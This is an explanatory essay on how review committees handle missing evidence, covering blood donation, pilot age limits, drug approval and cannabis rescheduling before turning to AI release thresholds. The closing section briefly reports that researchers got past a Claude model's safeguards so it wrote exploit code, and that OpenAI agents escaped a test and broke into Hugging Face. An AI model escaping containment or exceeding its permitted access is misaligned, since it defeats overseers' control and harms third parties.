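Several alternatives can also split the vote for change. Suppose three of nine members want a one-year deferral, three want individual screening and three want to keep the ban. Six members want change, but if each votes only for their favourite option, both alternatives lose 6–3. The blood advisers avoided this problem in 2014 because a working group had already narrowed the alternatives to one.

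Sometimes the rule itself prevents anyone from collecting the data needed to test an alternative. Manski points out that researchers can observe outcomes only for treatments that people received. He separates this problem from statistical noise, which shrinks as a sample grows. Counting more accidents among 58-year-old captains would have given the FAA a more precise accident rate for that age, but no data on the older captains its rule excluded.

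Even a good experiment may answer a slightly different question from the one a committee faces. Manski's example is an American preschool programme in which 67% of the children later finished high school, compared with 49% of those kept out of it. If a government offered the programme without requiring it, the graduation rate would fall between these figures, provided that no child does worse for attending or that parents choose at random. Without either assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 16% to 100%, because parents might choose badly for every child or well for every child. Manski concludes in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that institutions that habitually defer to the status quo can prevent a society from finding out whether new policies are any good.

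Even when a study is possible, someone has to pay for it, and advisory bodies such as the USPSTF do not fund studies. An agency that studies its own rule bears the cost and risks embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the agency.

Finally, committees may ask for more once the evidence they requested arrives. The blood advisers added a monitoring system to their demands in 2013, and the FAA's main worry about pilots shifted from heart attacks to slow mental decline, which was much harder to measure.

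A committee can ask for new evidence in good faith, since research often reveals problems that nobody had thought of. The first German results on skin cancer looked good after five years but poor after ten, so the American panel would have been wrong to stop asking questions. But a committee that never commits to a standard can always find another gap in the evidence, whether or not it means to.

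### Is the missing evidence only a pretext?

Critics often explained the delays more simply, as the result of officials' prejudice against gay men or younger pilots' desire for the older captains' seats. They saw requests for more evidence as a polite way of refusing. If they were right, the reviews were not stalled for lack of evidence, and better data would not have ended them.

Reviewers who sincerely lack evidence should behave differently from those who use its absence as a pretext. Sincere reviewers should be able to say what evidence would change their minds, and should change them when it arrives. They should also demand similar proof for similar rules, be equally hard on weak studies from either side, and welcome any easy way to learn more. Reviewers who use missing evidence as a pretext have no reason to do any of this, and may drop their demands once the politics change.

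The blood reviews contain evidence both for and against prejudice. There is no obvious scientific reason why the FDA was so much stricter with gay men than with the partners of people known to have HIV. But the advisers named the research they wanted and backed a change once they had most of it. The FDA also kept other lifetime deferrals for lack of data, though this is weak evidence against prejudice, because drug users and sex workers face plenty of it too. Real uncertainty probably explains most of the advisers' votes, but prejudice may still have influenced who carried the burden of proof.

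The suspicion is stronger with the age limit for pilots. The FAA gave too much credit to weak studies that supported its limit and neglected cheap ways to learn more. It then dropped its demand for a medical test when the international rule changed. Politics was not the only thing that had changed, though, because pairing older captains with younger colleagues was a real safeguard. Congress's decision to bar accident investigators from studying pilots over 60 is harder to excuse, because it suggests that Congress did not want an answer.

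Skin cancer screening is the best evidence that revision can stall even when no one is using missing evidence as a pretext. The panel kept giving the same answer, although no comparable prejudice or rivalry was involved.

### The case for waiting

In the 1970s, economists studying wild land worked out the best argument for waiting. A government that floods a valley for a reservoir can't get the valley back, but one that waits can still flood it later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that keeping this choice open has a value of its own if people may learn more in the meantime. Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD credits the idea to them and to Henry, who published it in the same year.

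An illustration with invented numbers shows how large this value can be. An alternative rule would gain 10 units of benefit a year with probability 0.7 and lose 20 a year with probability 0.3. Its expected value is:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 a year

Suppose that adopting an alternative rule at once is worth 10 on average over ten years, that nobody can undo the change, and that researchers elsewhere will discover after one year whether the alternative is good. A committee that waits gains nothing in the first year. It then adopts the alternative only if it is good, which has a probability of 0.7 and would be worth 10 a year. Waiting is therefore worth an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7 a year after the first, or 63 over the remaining nine years. The committee should wait, even though the alternative looks better than the existing rule on average.

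The OECD lists three conditions for this argument: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the committee could reverse the change, it could adopt the rule at once, learn from experience and go back if necessary. That would be worth 1 + 63 = 64, slightly more than waiting. If nobody will learn anything, waiting is worth nothing and immediate adoption is worth 10. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that for a simple choice between acting and not acting, the option value can never exceed the value of the information. A committee can therefore appeal to the value of waiting only if it expects to learn something specific.

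An agency that changed its rules on blood or pilots could have restored the old limit within months, but an infection or a crash might have done irreversible harm before anyone noticed. Keeping a rule can do irreversible harm as well. A pilot who had to retire at 60 does not get those years back, and a man may die of a prostate cancer that screening would have caught. Money can also be hard to recover, as the OECD points out, if it has been spent on equipment with only one use. That gave the EPA some reason to hesitate before making power stations buy more filters, but waiting too long could harm the fish in the Adirondacks.

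Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. They contrast it with dependent learning, where people can discover the consequences of development only by developing something, as when an oil company has to drill a few wells to learn what lies under the seabed. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, though how much depends on how quickly a small amount of development reveals the answer. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common in conservation, since biologists can study a forest without cutting it down.

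The case of pilots over 60 was more like that of the oil wells, because somebody had to let them fly to get the evidence. American blood officials were in an easier position. Australia was already trying a one-year deferral, and they could learn from it at no risk to American patients. That made it reasonable for them to wait for a while, but only because Australia had gone ahead.

### The case against waiting

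In *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, Manski argues that, where feasible, it is better for a planner to decide how many people should get the old policy and how many the new one than to choose one policy for everyone. The exceptions are cases with large fixed costs or ethical objections.

He suggests answering it with a criterion called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. The planner considers every possible state of the world and picks the share whose greatest possible regret is smallest. If the existing policy is worth *W*, and the new one could be worth anything from *L* at worst to *U* at best, the share of people who should get the new policy is:

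share = (*U* − *W*) ÷ (*U* − *L*)

In Manski's example, pupils under an existing curriculum complete 2.7 years of high school on average. With an extra summer programme, the average might be anything from 0 to 4 years. Under the minimax-regret criterion, the planner therefore assigns (4 − 2.7) ÷ 4, or 32.5%, of pupils to the programme. As results come in, that share rises year by year to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. No group of pupils is sacrificed for later ones, because the planner treats each group as well as the criterion and the available knowledge allow.

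Manski also notes that modern medical ethics permits a randomised trial only when nobody can say which treatment is better. Committees stalled by missing evidence are in the same position, but they treat not knowing which rule is better as a reason not to try an alternative.

Diversification has limits. Many people object to treating identical cases differently, although governments do it when they randomly pick taxpayers for audits or citizens for juries. Some effects also spread beyond the people who get the new policy. Manski concedes this for carbon emissions, and the same is true of sulfur drifting from one state to another. Passengers on a trial flight would also bear a risk they had not chosen, as the court pointed out in the pilots' case.

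Montiel Olea and colleagues found that when the data leave enough doubt about which policy is better, infinitely many decision rules satisfy minimax regret, and different ones can recommend different policies from the same data. They also proved that in such problems no decision rule beats another in every possible state of the world. A committee that always keeps the old rule therefore can't be accused of a plain logical error, and the case against it has to rest on what it gives up by never learning whether an alternative is better.

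### When every review is right and the series is wrong

A variation on the earlier illustration shows how much that can be. The alternative still gains 10 units a year if it is good and loses 20 if it is bad, but now the probability that it is good is 0.6. Its expected value is:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 a year

A committee that must choose between the two rules is right to keep the existing one, whose value is set at zero. If it first learned whether the alternative was good or bad, it would adopt a good one and reject a bad one, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 = 6 a year over keeping the existing rule. This expected gain from learning something before deciding is called the value of information.

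Suppose the committee could learn the truth by trying the alternative in 5% of cases for one year. The expected loss from the trial would be 5% of 2, or 0.1, and acting on the result would make up for it in about six days.

If the committee meets every five years and nobody runs a trial, it will rightly refuse the alternative every time and gain nothing over 25 years. A trial in the first year would have gained 24 × 6 = 144 on average, less 0.1 for the trial itself. The committee chooses correctly between the two rules at each review, but it never considers running a trial.

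The conclusion depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. If the possible loss is 2,000 a year instead of 20, the same trial looks much less attractive:

| | Possible loss of 20 | Possible loss of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of adopting the alternative now | −2 a year | −794 a year |
| Value of knowing the truth first | 6 a year | 6 a year |
| Expected cost of the trial | 0.1 | 39.7 |
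| Time to repay that cost | About 6 days | Almost 7 years |
| Share under minimax regret | 33% | 0.5% |

The value of information stays at 6 because a committee that knows the truth never adopts a bad rule, however bad it is. But the trial now has a 40% chance of a 100-unit loss, and its result is useful only if the question still matters seven years later. In prostate screening, doctors may have switched to another test by then. A committee could reasonably refuse such a trial or insist on a much smaller one. Under Manski's criterion, the committee would assign only about one case in 200 to the alternative.

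The illustration also assumes that the trial would settle the question, which trials of blood donors or pilots would almost certainly not have done. If the trial had only a one in ten chance of settling it, the value of running it would fall to 0.6 a year. With a possible loss of 20, the trial would still make up for its risk in about two months, but with a possible loss of 2,000 it would take 66 years. The American officials therefore had a sound reason to give up on a trial of blood donors. They had less excuse for neglecting evidence that put nobody at extra risk, such as other countries' experience, because even a small chance of learning something is worth taking when very little can be lost by trying.

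### When waiting is justified

Waiting is easy to defend when four conditions hold:

- A mistake could do serious harm before anyone noticed and reversed it.
- The existing rule does little harm in the meantime, including harm that nobody can undo later.
- Somebody is collecting evidence that could change the decision, and the reviewers have said when they will look at it and what result would persuade them.
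- Nobody can get useful evidence sooner at an acceptable risk.

The most important condition is that evidence is on its way. If none is coming, the committee has nothing to wait for and should decide on what it knows. It may well keep the existing rule, as in the illustration, but it should then call this a decision and give its reasons.

Some of the verdicts in the table are debatable. The skin cancer panel had little chance of getting a large enough trial, and its stalling did less harm than a ban on screening would have. The EPA had a decent case for waiting the five years its field programme was meant to take, but not for waiting 12 years to set a new sulfur standard.

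| Review | Serious harm from a mistake? | Harm from waiting | Evidence on its way? | Safe way to learn sooner? | Was waiting justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood ban, 2010 | Yes, but unlikely | Unfair exclusion, fewer donors | Yes | Partly, from Australia | For a few years |
| Pilots' age limit, 1995 | Yes | Careers ended at 60 | No firm plan | Yes, from pilots over 60 already flying | No |
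| Skin cancer screening, 2023 | Some, from unnecessary treatment | Unknown | Little | Not easily | Only weakly |
| Prostate screening for Black men, 2026 | Yes, from unnecessary treatment | Possibly avoidable deaths | Yes, from TRANSFORM | Not easily | Yes, if ministers set a date to decide |
| Sulfur standard, 2012 | Mostly wasted money | Continuing damage to lakes | Yes | Partly, with a cruder limit | For about five years |

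## How can a rule be changed before the alternatives have been fully tested?

A decision-maker that lacks comparative evidence can sometimes change a rule in a way that produces the evidence afterwards. Canada did this by shortening its blood donor deferral period in steps. Other agencies have paid for a treatment only while researchers collect data on it, written a review date into a rule, or changed a rule for one group before the rest. American health officials had little new evidence that cannabis worked, so they instead changed the legal test it had to pass.

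### Paying for a treatment while researchers study it

Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary". FDA approval doesn't establish that a treatment meets this standard, because the trials behind an approval often include few elderly patients. If Medicare officials think a treatment is promising but the data on older patients are too limited, they can use a procedure called coverage with evidence development. Medicare then pays for the treatment only if the patient joins an approved clinical trial or a registry, which is a database of people who receive the treatment. Officials usually list the questions they want answered. They can reopen the decision later, on their own initiative or at someone's request, and then drop the data requirement, keep it or end national coverage.

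*Coverage With Evidence Development* (2022) counts 27 such decisions from 2005 to 2022. In four of them, officials judged the evidence good enough and dropped the requirement after 4 to 12 years. In two others, they ended national coverage after 10 and 13 years and left the choice to regional contractors. The other 21 were still open, at least one after 16 years.

One of the two withdrawals did not settle any question. In 2011 Medicare agreed to cover home oxygen for cluster headaches, which cause attacks of severe pain on one side of the head, but only for patients who took part in a study. Ten years later nobody had set one up. No company stood to gain much from selling more oxygen, and researchers had little doubt left to resolve. Without a study, patients got nothing from the decision, so the compromise was in practice a refusal.

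By contrast, a few manufacturers of implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, wanted a large new group of patients, and heart specialists wanted to know who benefited. A national registry therefore collected data for more than 12 years. Participating was a lot of work for hospitals, so many had good reason to leave once Medicare stopped requiring it in 2018.

The programme has produced a lot of research, mostly in cardiology. *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* lists 116 approved studies, of which 32 were complete by July 2023 and 53 had led to at least one publication. Cardiology accounted for 454 of the 556 publications. About half of the papers came from registries, which record how treated patients fared. Registries often have no untreated patients for comparison, so they can collect data for years without showing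 whether the treatment is better than the alternative.

The main failure is the lack of an end date. A company asked to pay for a study doesn't know how long the study must continue or what result would count as success, and it might lose its existing coverage if the result is bad. CMS's *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024), the current guidance from the agency that runs Medicare, has separate sections on control groups and on ending the requirement, so the agency is at least aware of both problems.

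### Approving a drug before the final trial

The FDA has had a similar arrangement with drug companies since 1992. A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer or feel better. For a serious disease, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that probably predicts such a benefit. The company may then sell the drug, but it must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

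By the end of 2021 the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials. Most of those trials were not yet due, but 35 of the drugs had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and nearly 12 years late.

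Counting individual trials makes the record look worse. ConsultantLive reported that 54 of the 100 trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021 were late. Half of the late trials had finished by then, typically about a year after the deadline, so the very long delays are exceptions. Outside cancer, 93% of trials were late, compared with 46% for cancer drugs, though there were only about 16 non-cancer trials.

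Companies have little reason to hurry confirmatory trials, since they are already selling the drug and a bad result could end sales. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial that might assign them a placebo when their own doctor can prescribe the drug. AJMC (2025), a journal on managed care, quoted the inspector general's estimate that Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose confirmatory trials were overdue.

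A drug can stay approved for years even after a trial clearly fails to show that it works. The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a confirmatory trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the company asked for a hearing, and the drug stayed approved until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must now report on the trial's progress every six months, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The law also gave the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing an approval. Starting the trial early is probably the most useful change, because recruiting is easier while patients can't get the drug outside the trial. But in January 2025 the inspector general still described the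 confirmatory trial as a safeguard that "has been limited in execution", as Pharmacy Times (2025) reported.

### Writing the review into the rule

Medicare's open-ended decisions show why it helps to settle the terms of a review in advance. Scholars call this practice planned adaptation or planned adaptive regulation. A rule designed this way specifies when it will be reviewed, what data reviewers will use, who will pay for the data, and what result would trigger a change.

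For two summers, the lakeside town could reopen its beach 24 hours after a storm instead of 72, while the county health department uses money set aside for the purpose to survey the swimmers. If more than 3% of those who swam early fell ill, the 72-hour closure would return automatically in October. If fewer than 1% did, the shorter closure would become permanent. The town would also have to decide beforehand what to do if the figure fell in between or too few swimmers answered the survey.

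*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) is an early survey of the practice in American environmental, health and safety regulation. Interest has since spread to newer technologies. Participants at a 2016 conference discussed applying it to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine, according to *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a report from IRGC, an international council on risk.

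Many rules come with a review date, but far fewer specify in advance what result would change them. European health insurers run schemes that cover medical devices while researchers collect data, and *Coverage with evidence development schemes for medical devices in Europe* reports that most had no advance rule linking the results to a decision. In 22 of the 24 schemes with a known outcome, the insurer either confirmed coverage or, because the data were poor, extended the scheme. The insurers may have chosen good devices, or they may have found it hard to stop paying for devices that doctors were already using. Without a standard set in advance, it is difficult to tell which.

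In the Dutch scheme, everyone involved signed an agreement stating how effective a device had to be to keep its coverage. The agreement also covered how to withdraw the device if it fell short or if the data were too poor to decide. This second provision matters because hard studies most often produce unclear results. In an ordinary European scheme, unclear evidence tends to favour the new device over the old rule, because payment has already begun. The Dutch decided what would happen if the evidence was unclear before anyone had a result to defend. Since 2019 they have also run a conditional programme for certain medicines, including drugs for rare diseases. Versteeg, Stam and colleagues (2025) review it in *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit*.

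A review date alone can slip, as it did with the EPA's sulfur standard. The agency did better with fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. When it set its first standard for them in 1997, critics objected that outsiders had not checked the data behind the two main studies. President Clinton told the agency to complete another review by July 2002, before any new controls took effect. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, obtained the data and largely reproduced the original results in 2000. This was in time for the review, but the EPA did not finish it until 2006, when it cut the daily limit almost in half and left the annual limit unchanged.

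### Changing the rule for some and not others

None of these methods guarantees a comparison group. An agency can create one by introducing a change in stages. It divides the regions, hospitals or companies that the rule covers into groups, preferably by lottery, and changes the rule for one group first. Until the others follow, they show what would have happened without the change:

effect of the new rule = change in the early group − change in the late group

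If injuries fall by 30 per million people in the early group and by 20 in the late group, the new rule probably accounts for 10 of the 30. With a simple before-and-after comparison, all 30 would have seemed to be due to the rule. The Australian states did roughly this by accident with their blood deferrals.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, deliberately changed a rule before the alternatives had been fully tested. Since 1938, its "uptick" rule had generally barred traders from selling a share short while its price was falling. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, and officials feared that they would push a falling price down further. After more than 60 years, nobody could say whether the rule prevented this, because it applied to nearly all the shares on the main exchange.

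In 2004 the SEC ranked the shares of about 3,000 large companies by trading volume and picked every third one. From May 2005 it suspended its restrictions on short selling for those shares and kept the restrictions for the rest. Traders sold the exempt shares short somewhat more often, but economists found little difference in daily returns or in how much prices swung. The SEC abolished the restrictions in the summer of 2007.

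The limited trial had taken place in a fairly calm market, and prices crashed the following year. Many investors and politicians blamed the absence of the rule, and in February 2010 the SEC adopted a narrower restriction that applies once a share has fallen 10% in a day. The trial had tested the rule well in ordinary conditions, but the rule's supporters cared most about panics, and none had occurred during the trial. Randomisation can't show how a rule performs in conditions that don't occur during a trial, but an agency can run the trial for longer or keep a fallback ready for those conditions.

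### Changing the test: cannabis

American law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, bans a drug except in approved research. Congress put cannabis there in 1970, alongside heroin, but let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) move drugs between schedules. The DEA has long insisted that any drug without a "currently accepted medical use" must stay in Schedule I, however modest its dangers. Congress never defined that phrase, so whether a drug could leave Schedule I depended largely on how the DEA interpreted it.

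From 1992 the DEA accepted either FDA approval or a pass on a five-part test. Office of Legal Counsel's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, lists the five requirements:

- The drug's chemistry is known and reproducible.
- There are adequate safety studies.
- Adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works.
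- Qualified experts accept it.
- Scientific evidence about it is widely available.

The DEA used this test to reject petitions in 2001, 2011 and 2016. *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling* (Mikos, 2024) explains that the main obstacle was the demand for well-controlled studies. Health officials had reviewed hundreds of studies and found none that met the standard. Schedule I itself made such studies harder to run by placing extra restrictions on research. This Catch-22 was milder than the one the pilots faced, because the law at least permitted the research.

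President Biden asked for a new review in October 2022. The Department of Health and Human Services responded in August 2023, using a two-part test it had devised. The first part requires licensed practitioners to have widespread experience of using the drug under state programmes that medical regulators recognise. The second requires "some credible scientific support" for at least one of those uses.

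Cannabis easily passed the first part of the new test. Thirty-eight states had legalised medical use, and more than 30,000 practitioners could recommend it to over six million registered patients. About 15 conditions qualified. Officials examined the science for seven of them and found enough support for three: pain, loss of appetite caused by illness, and nausea and vomiting. They still had no trial that met the old standard, and they rated the evidence for several uses as low to moderate in quality. Mikos concludes that the result changed because of the new test rather than any scientific breakthrough.

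The Office of Legal Counsel defended the change in April 2024, calling the old approach "impermissibly narrow". It argued that "accepted" means widely used or generally approved, so the DEA could not ignore what doctors and their regulators do. The office acknowledged some tension with court rulings from the 1990s that had upheld the DEA's approach, but said the petitioners in those cases had offered only anecdotes about doctors' views. In 1991 the same court had struck down an earlier DEA requirement that a substantial share of doctors use the drug, because it seemed impossible for a Schedule I drug to meet. States later made it possible to meet that requirement by legalising medical cannabis despite the federal ban.

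Opponents say the health department simply made the test easier to pass. At a DEA hearing in the summer of 2026, an FDA official, Dominic Chiapperino, conceded that cannabis would probably have failed the old test. He also said that his team had begun its review under that test and was not formally told to switch until July 2023, according to National Law Review's *Inside the DEA Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing*. A lawyer for two of the opponents argued that one could find some "credible scientific support" for almost any Schedule I drug.

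After defending the old test for decades, the DEA now had to defend the new one. In its August brief, it replied that it was bound by the Justice Department's opinion (DEA, 2026). It also argued that the law requires only one accepted medical use and that cannabis had three.

The reply is fairly strong as an interpretation of the word "accepted", but weaker as an answer to the worry about evidence, because a treatment can be widely accepted without helping anyone. Six million patients could have provided excellent data on benefits and harms, but only 20 of the 38 states track adverse events, and only 10 require training for practitioners. Kenneth Finn, a pain doctor and one of the opponents, testified that he had registered as a patient himself and got approval by video or phone in under a minute.

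The claim that almost any drug could pass is overstated because it leaves out the first part of the test. Mikos points out that supporters of psilocybin or LSD would have to win over voters in many states before doctors could gain the required experience. He thinks no other Schedule I drug is likely to win that support soon. The health department therefore replaced a scientific requirement with a largely political one, which is easier for cannabis to meet but perhaps just as hard for every other drug.

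The department had good reason to replace a test that required evidence the rule itself made hard to collect. But it switched tests during the review and did not acknowledge the change in its 2023 recommendation. A reviewer who wants to change the standard of proof should say so and defend the new standard before applying it. Otherwise, even people who like the result have reason to wonder whether the reviewer chose the standard to get that result.

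The first change to take effect did not need the new test. In April 2026 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, moved FDA-approved cannabis products and state-licensed medical cannabis to Schedule III, which also contains ketamine. According to Frantz Ward's *DOJ Places FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana in Schedule III* (2026), he used a power that lets him choose a schedule without making the usual findings when carrying out international drug treaties. As of November 25, opponents were asking a federal appeals court to reverse the order, according to Reisman's *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed* (2026).

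The two-part test still matters for a separate proposal to reschedule all cannabis, including recreational cannabis. The judge hearing the case paused it on September 29, after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised gaps in how the DEA and FDA schedule drugs. The auditors did not say that the cannabis evaluation was wrong (National Law Review, *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused*, 2026). In October the judge refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more briefs, according to NORML, a group that campaigns for legal cannabis (*Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). The parties had filed them by November 6 (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026). The head of the DEA can reject the judge's recommendation.

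### What each method needs

Provisional coverage, accelerated approval and staged introduction all expose some people to a rule that may be worse, so they suit cases where an agency can stop or reverse any harm. Medicare can stop paying for a scan with little loss, but it can't easily take back an implanted device. The FAA could not have undone a crash in a trial of older pilots.

Staged introduction also needs outcomes that are frequent enough to compare. The SEC had new prices for hundreds of shares every day, whereas infections from transfusions are too rare to compare in this way. A blood agency could have compared how honestly donors answered the questionnaire, but it would then have had to argue that honesty reliably predicted infections. Accelerated approval relies on the same kind of argument about early signs, and Makena shows that such an argument can be wrong.

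Every method that depends on collecting evidence later needs someone with the money and the duty to collect it. Drug and device companies will often pay if the result could open a market, as it did for defibrillators, but they have less reason to once they are selling the product. For something like oxygen, the agency has to fund the work or find a sponsor before it announces the condition. A planned review needs a committed funder even more, because its trigger is useless without data. A new legal test can work with existing evidence, which is a large part of its appeal, but it gives nobody a reason to find out whether the change was a good idea.

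Finally, an agency must be able to withdraw the change, because information has no value if nobody can act on it. The agency needs more than legal power to do this, because people and businesses quickly come to depend on a new rule. By October 30, 2026, six months after the medical cannabis order took effect, nearly 7,000 licensed businesses with more than $6 billion in revenue had applied to register under it, according to Legal 500's *Recent DEA Rescheduling Policies That Seem To Mar Earlier Marijuana Gains* (2026). An agency that wants a real chance of reversing a change should write the terms for doing so before making it, while few people have anything to lose.

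## Who advises on the thresholds for releasing AI models, and who decides?

Release thresholds for AI models require two kinds of review. Somebody has to judge whether a particular model crosses a threshold (a model review), and somebody has to judge whether the threshold itself is in the right place (a threshold review). Blood donation has the same division of work: a nurse checks whether a donor meets the current rules, while the FDA and its advisers consider whether the rules are right. By December 2026 companies and governments had several procedures for reviewing models but hardly any for reviewing thresholds.

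### How companies judge their own models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each field has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training enough extra help to create a known threat. Researchers call this extra help uplift, and OpenAI measures it against the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention.

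OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By the company's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt work until it has specified those safeguards.

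OpenAI's staff first run automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

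Missing evidence has opposite effects at these two stages. The strict rules apply only once the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, so doubt about what the model can do tends to favour release. OpenAI then has to show that its safeguards are good enough, so doubt about the safeguards should delay release. OpenAI reduces the first effect by starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. In August 2026 it paused work on its Astra model when it knew only that the model might be Critical, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

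For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact them. It keeps the advisory group's reasoning in internal records, and employees can ask for a summary. So outsiders can't see how the group divided, although they can see how an FDA panel votes.

The group may also be seeing fewer decisions than before. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on November 18, describes one safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviewed a report on every model covered. This may just be loose wording. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks,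 in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a similar document called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its executives decide on releases, but since April the company has given outsiders a larger formal role (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that estimate the danger from all the models it has deployed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board, can now request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. At OpenAI, the advisory group itself chooses whether to seek an independent opinion. The trust's new power does not allow it to block a release.

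In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, which is close to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible given the immature evidence, because it made a wrong judgment about the threshold matter less.

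Google DeepMind also leaves release decisions to internal bodies. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough to release. Outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have examined some of the company's models, but they do not decide whether to release them.

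### What governments check

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

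If the panel offers no view, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations still applies. The developer has the burden of proof above that threshold, and the Commission has it below. Designation does not stop a release in either case, but it requires the developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, to design a system for testing the capabilities of frontier AI models. Developers would voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy reported in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the tests would be classified, that the NSA's director would decide which models were covered, and that the White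 House intended to keep the whole framework secret. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its assessments of models.

The order leaves unclear what happens if the reviewers have not reached a view after 30 days. De Mooy wrote that the release of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model available only to selected users for its first two weeks, showed that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. She proposed that the developer should be free to release the model at the end of the period unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This would put the burden of proof on the government.

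She also thought the government could publish the threshold without revealing its tests. American export rules for encryption long worked this way, with a public limit on key length and classified methods for assessing products. A developer could then predict whether the government would want to examine its model. At present, developers can't do this, and a committee of outside experts can't judge whether the threshold is too high or too low.

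Although the system is voluntary, the government has other ways to stop a model. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had found flaws in software and in one case written code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to switch both models off worldwide, for 19 days by De Mooy's count. According to TechCentral, a South African technology news site, Anthropic said the negotiations that ended the shutdown had no rules, protocol or playbook. Lutnick did not need an adviser's finding or a published threshold to impose the controls.

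### Who reviews the thresholds

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of how severe harm could happen that the company uses to set its thresholds. It also considers capabilities that have no threshold yet and judges whether there is "sufficient evidence to recommend updates" to the framework. A capability can therefore lack its own threshold because evidence is missing, much as lakes had weak protection because the EPA was uncertain.

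One such capability is "long-range autonomy", which includes carrying out a long cyberattack without human direction. In April 2025 OpenAI considered its account of this danger too undeveloped to justify a threshold, but it required extra safeguards against it in models already rated High or Critical in another field. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A threshold might not have prevented this, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do and was not monitoring it.

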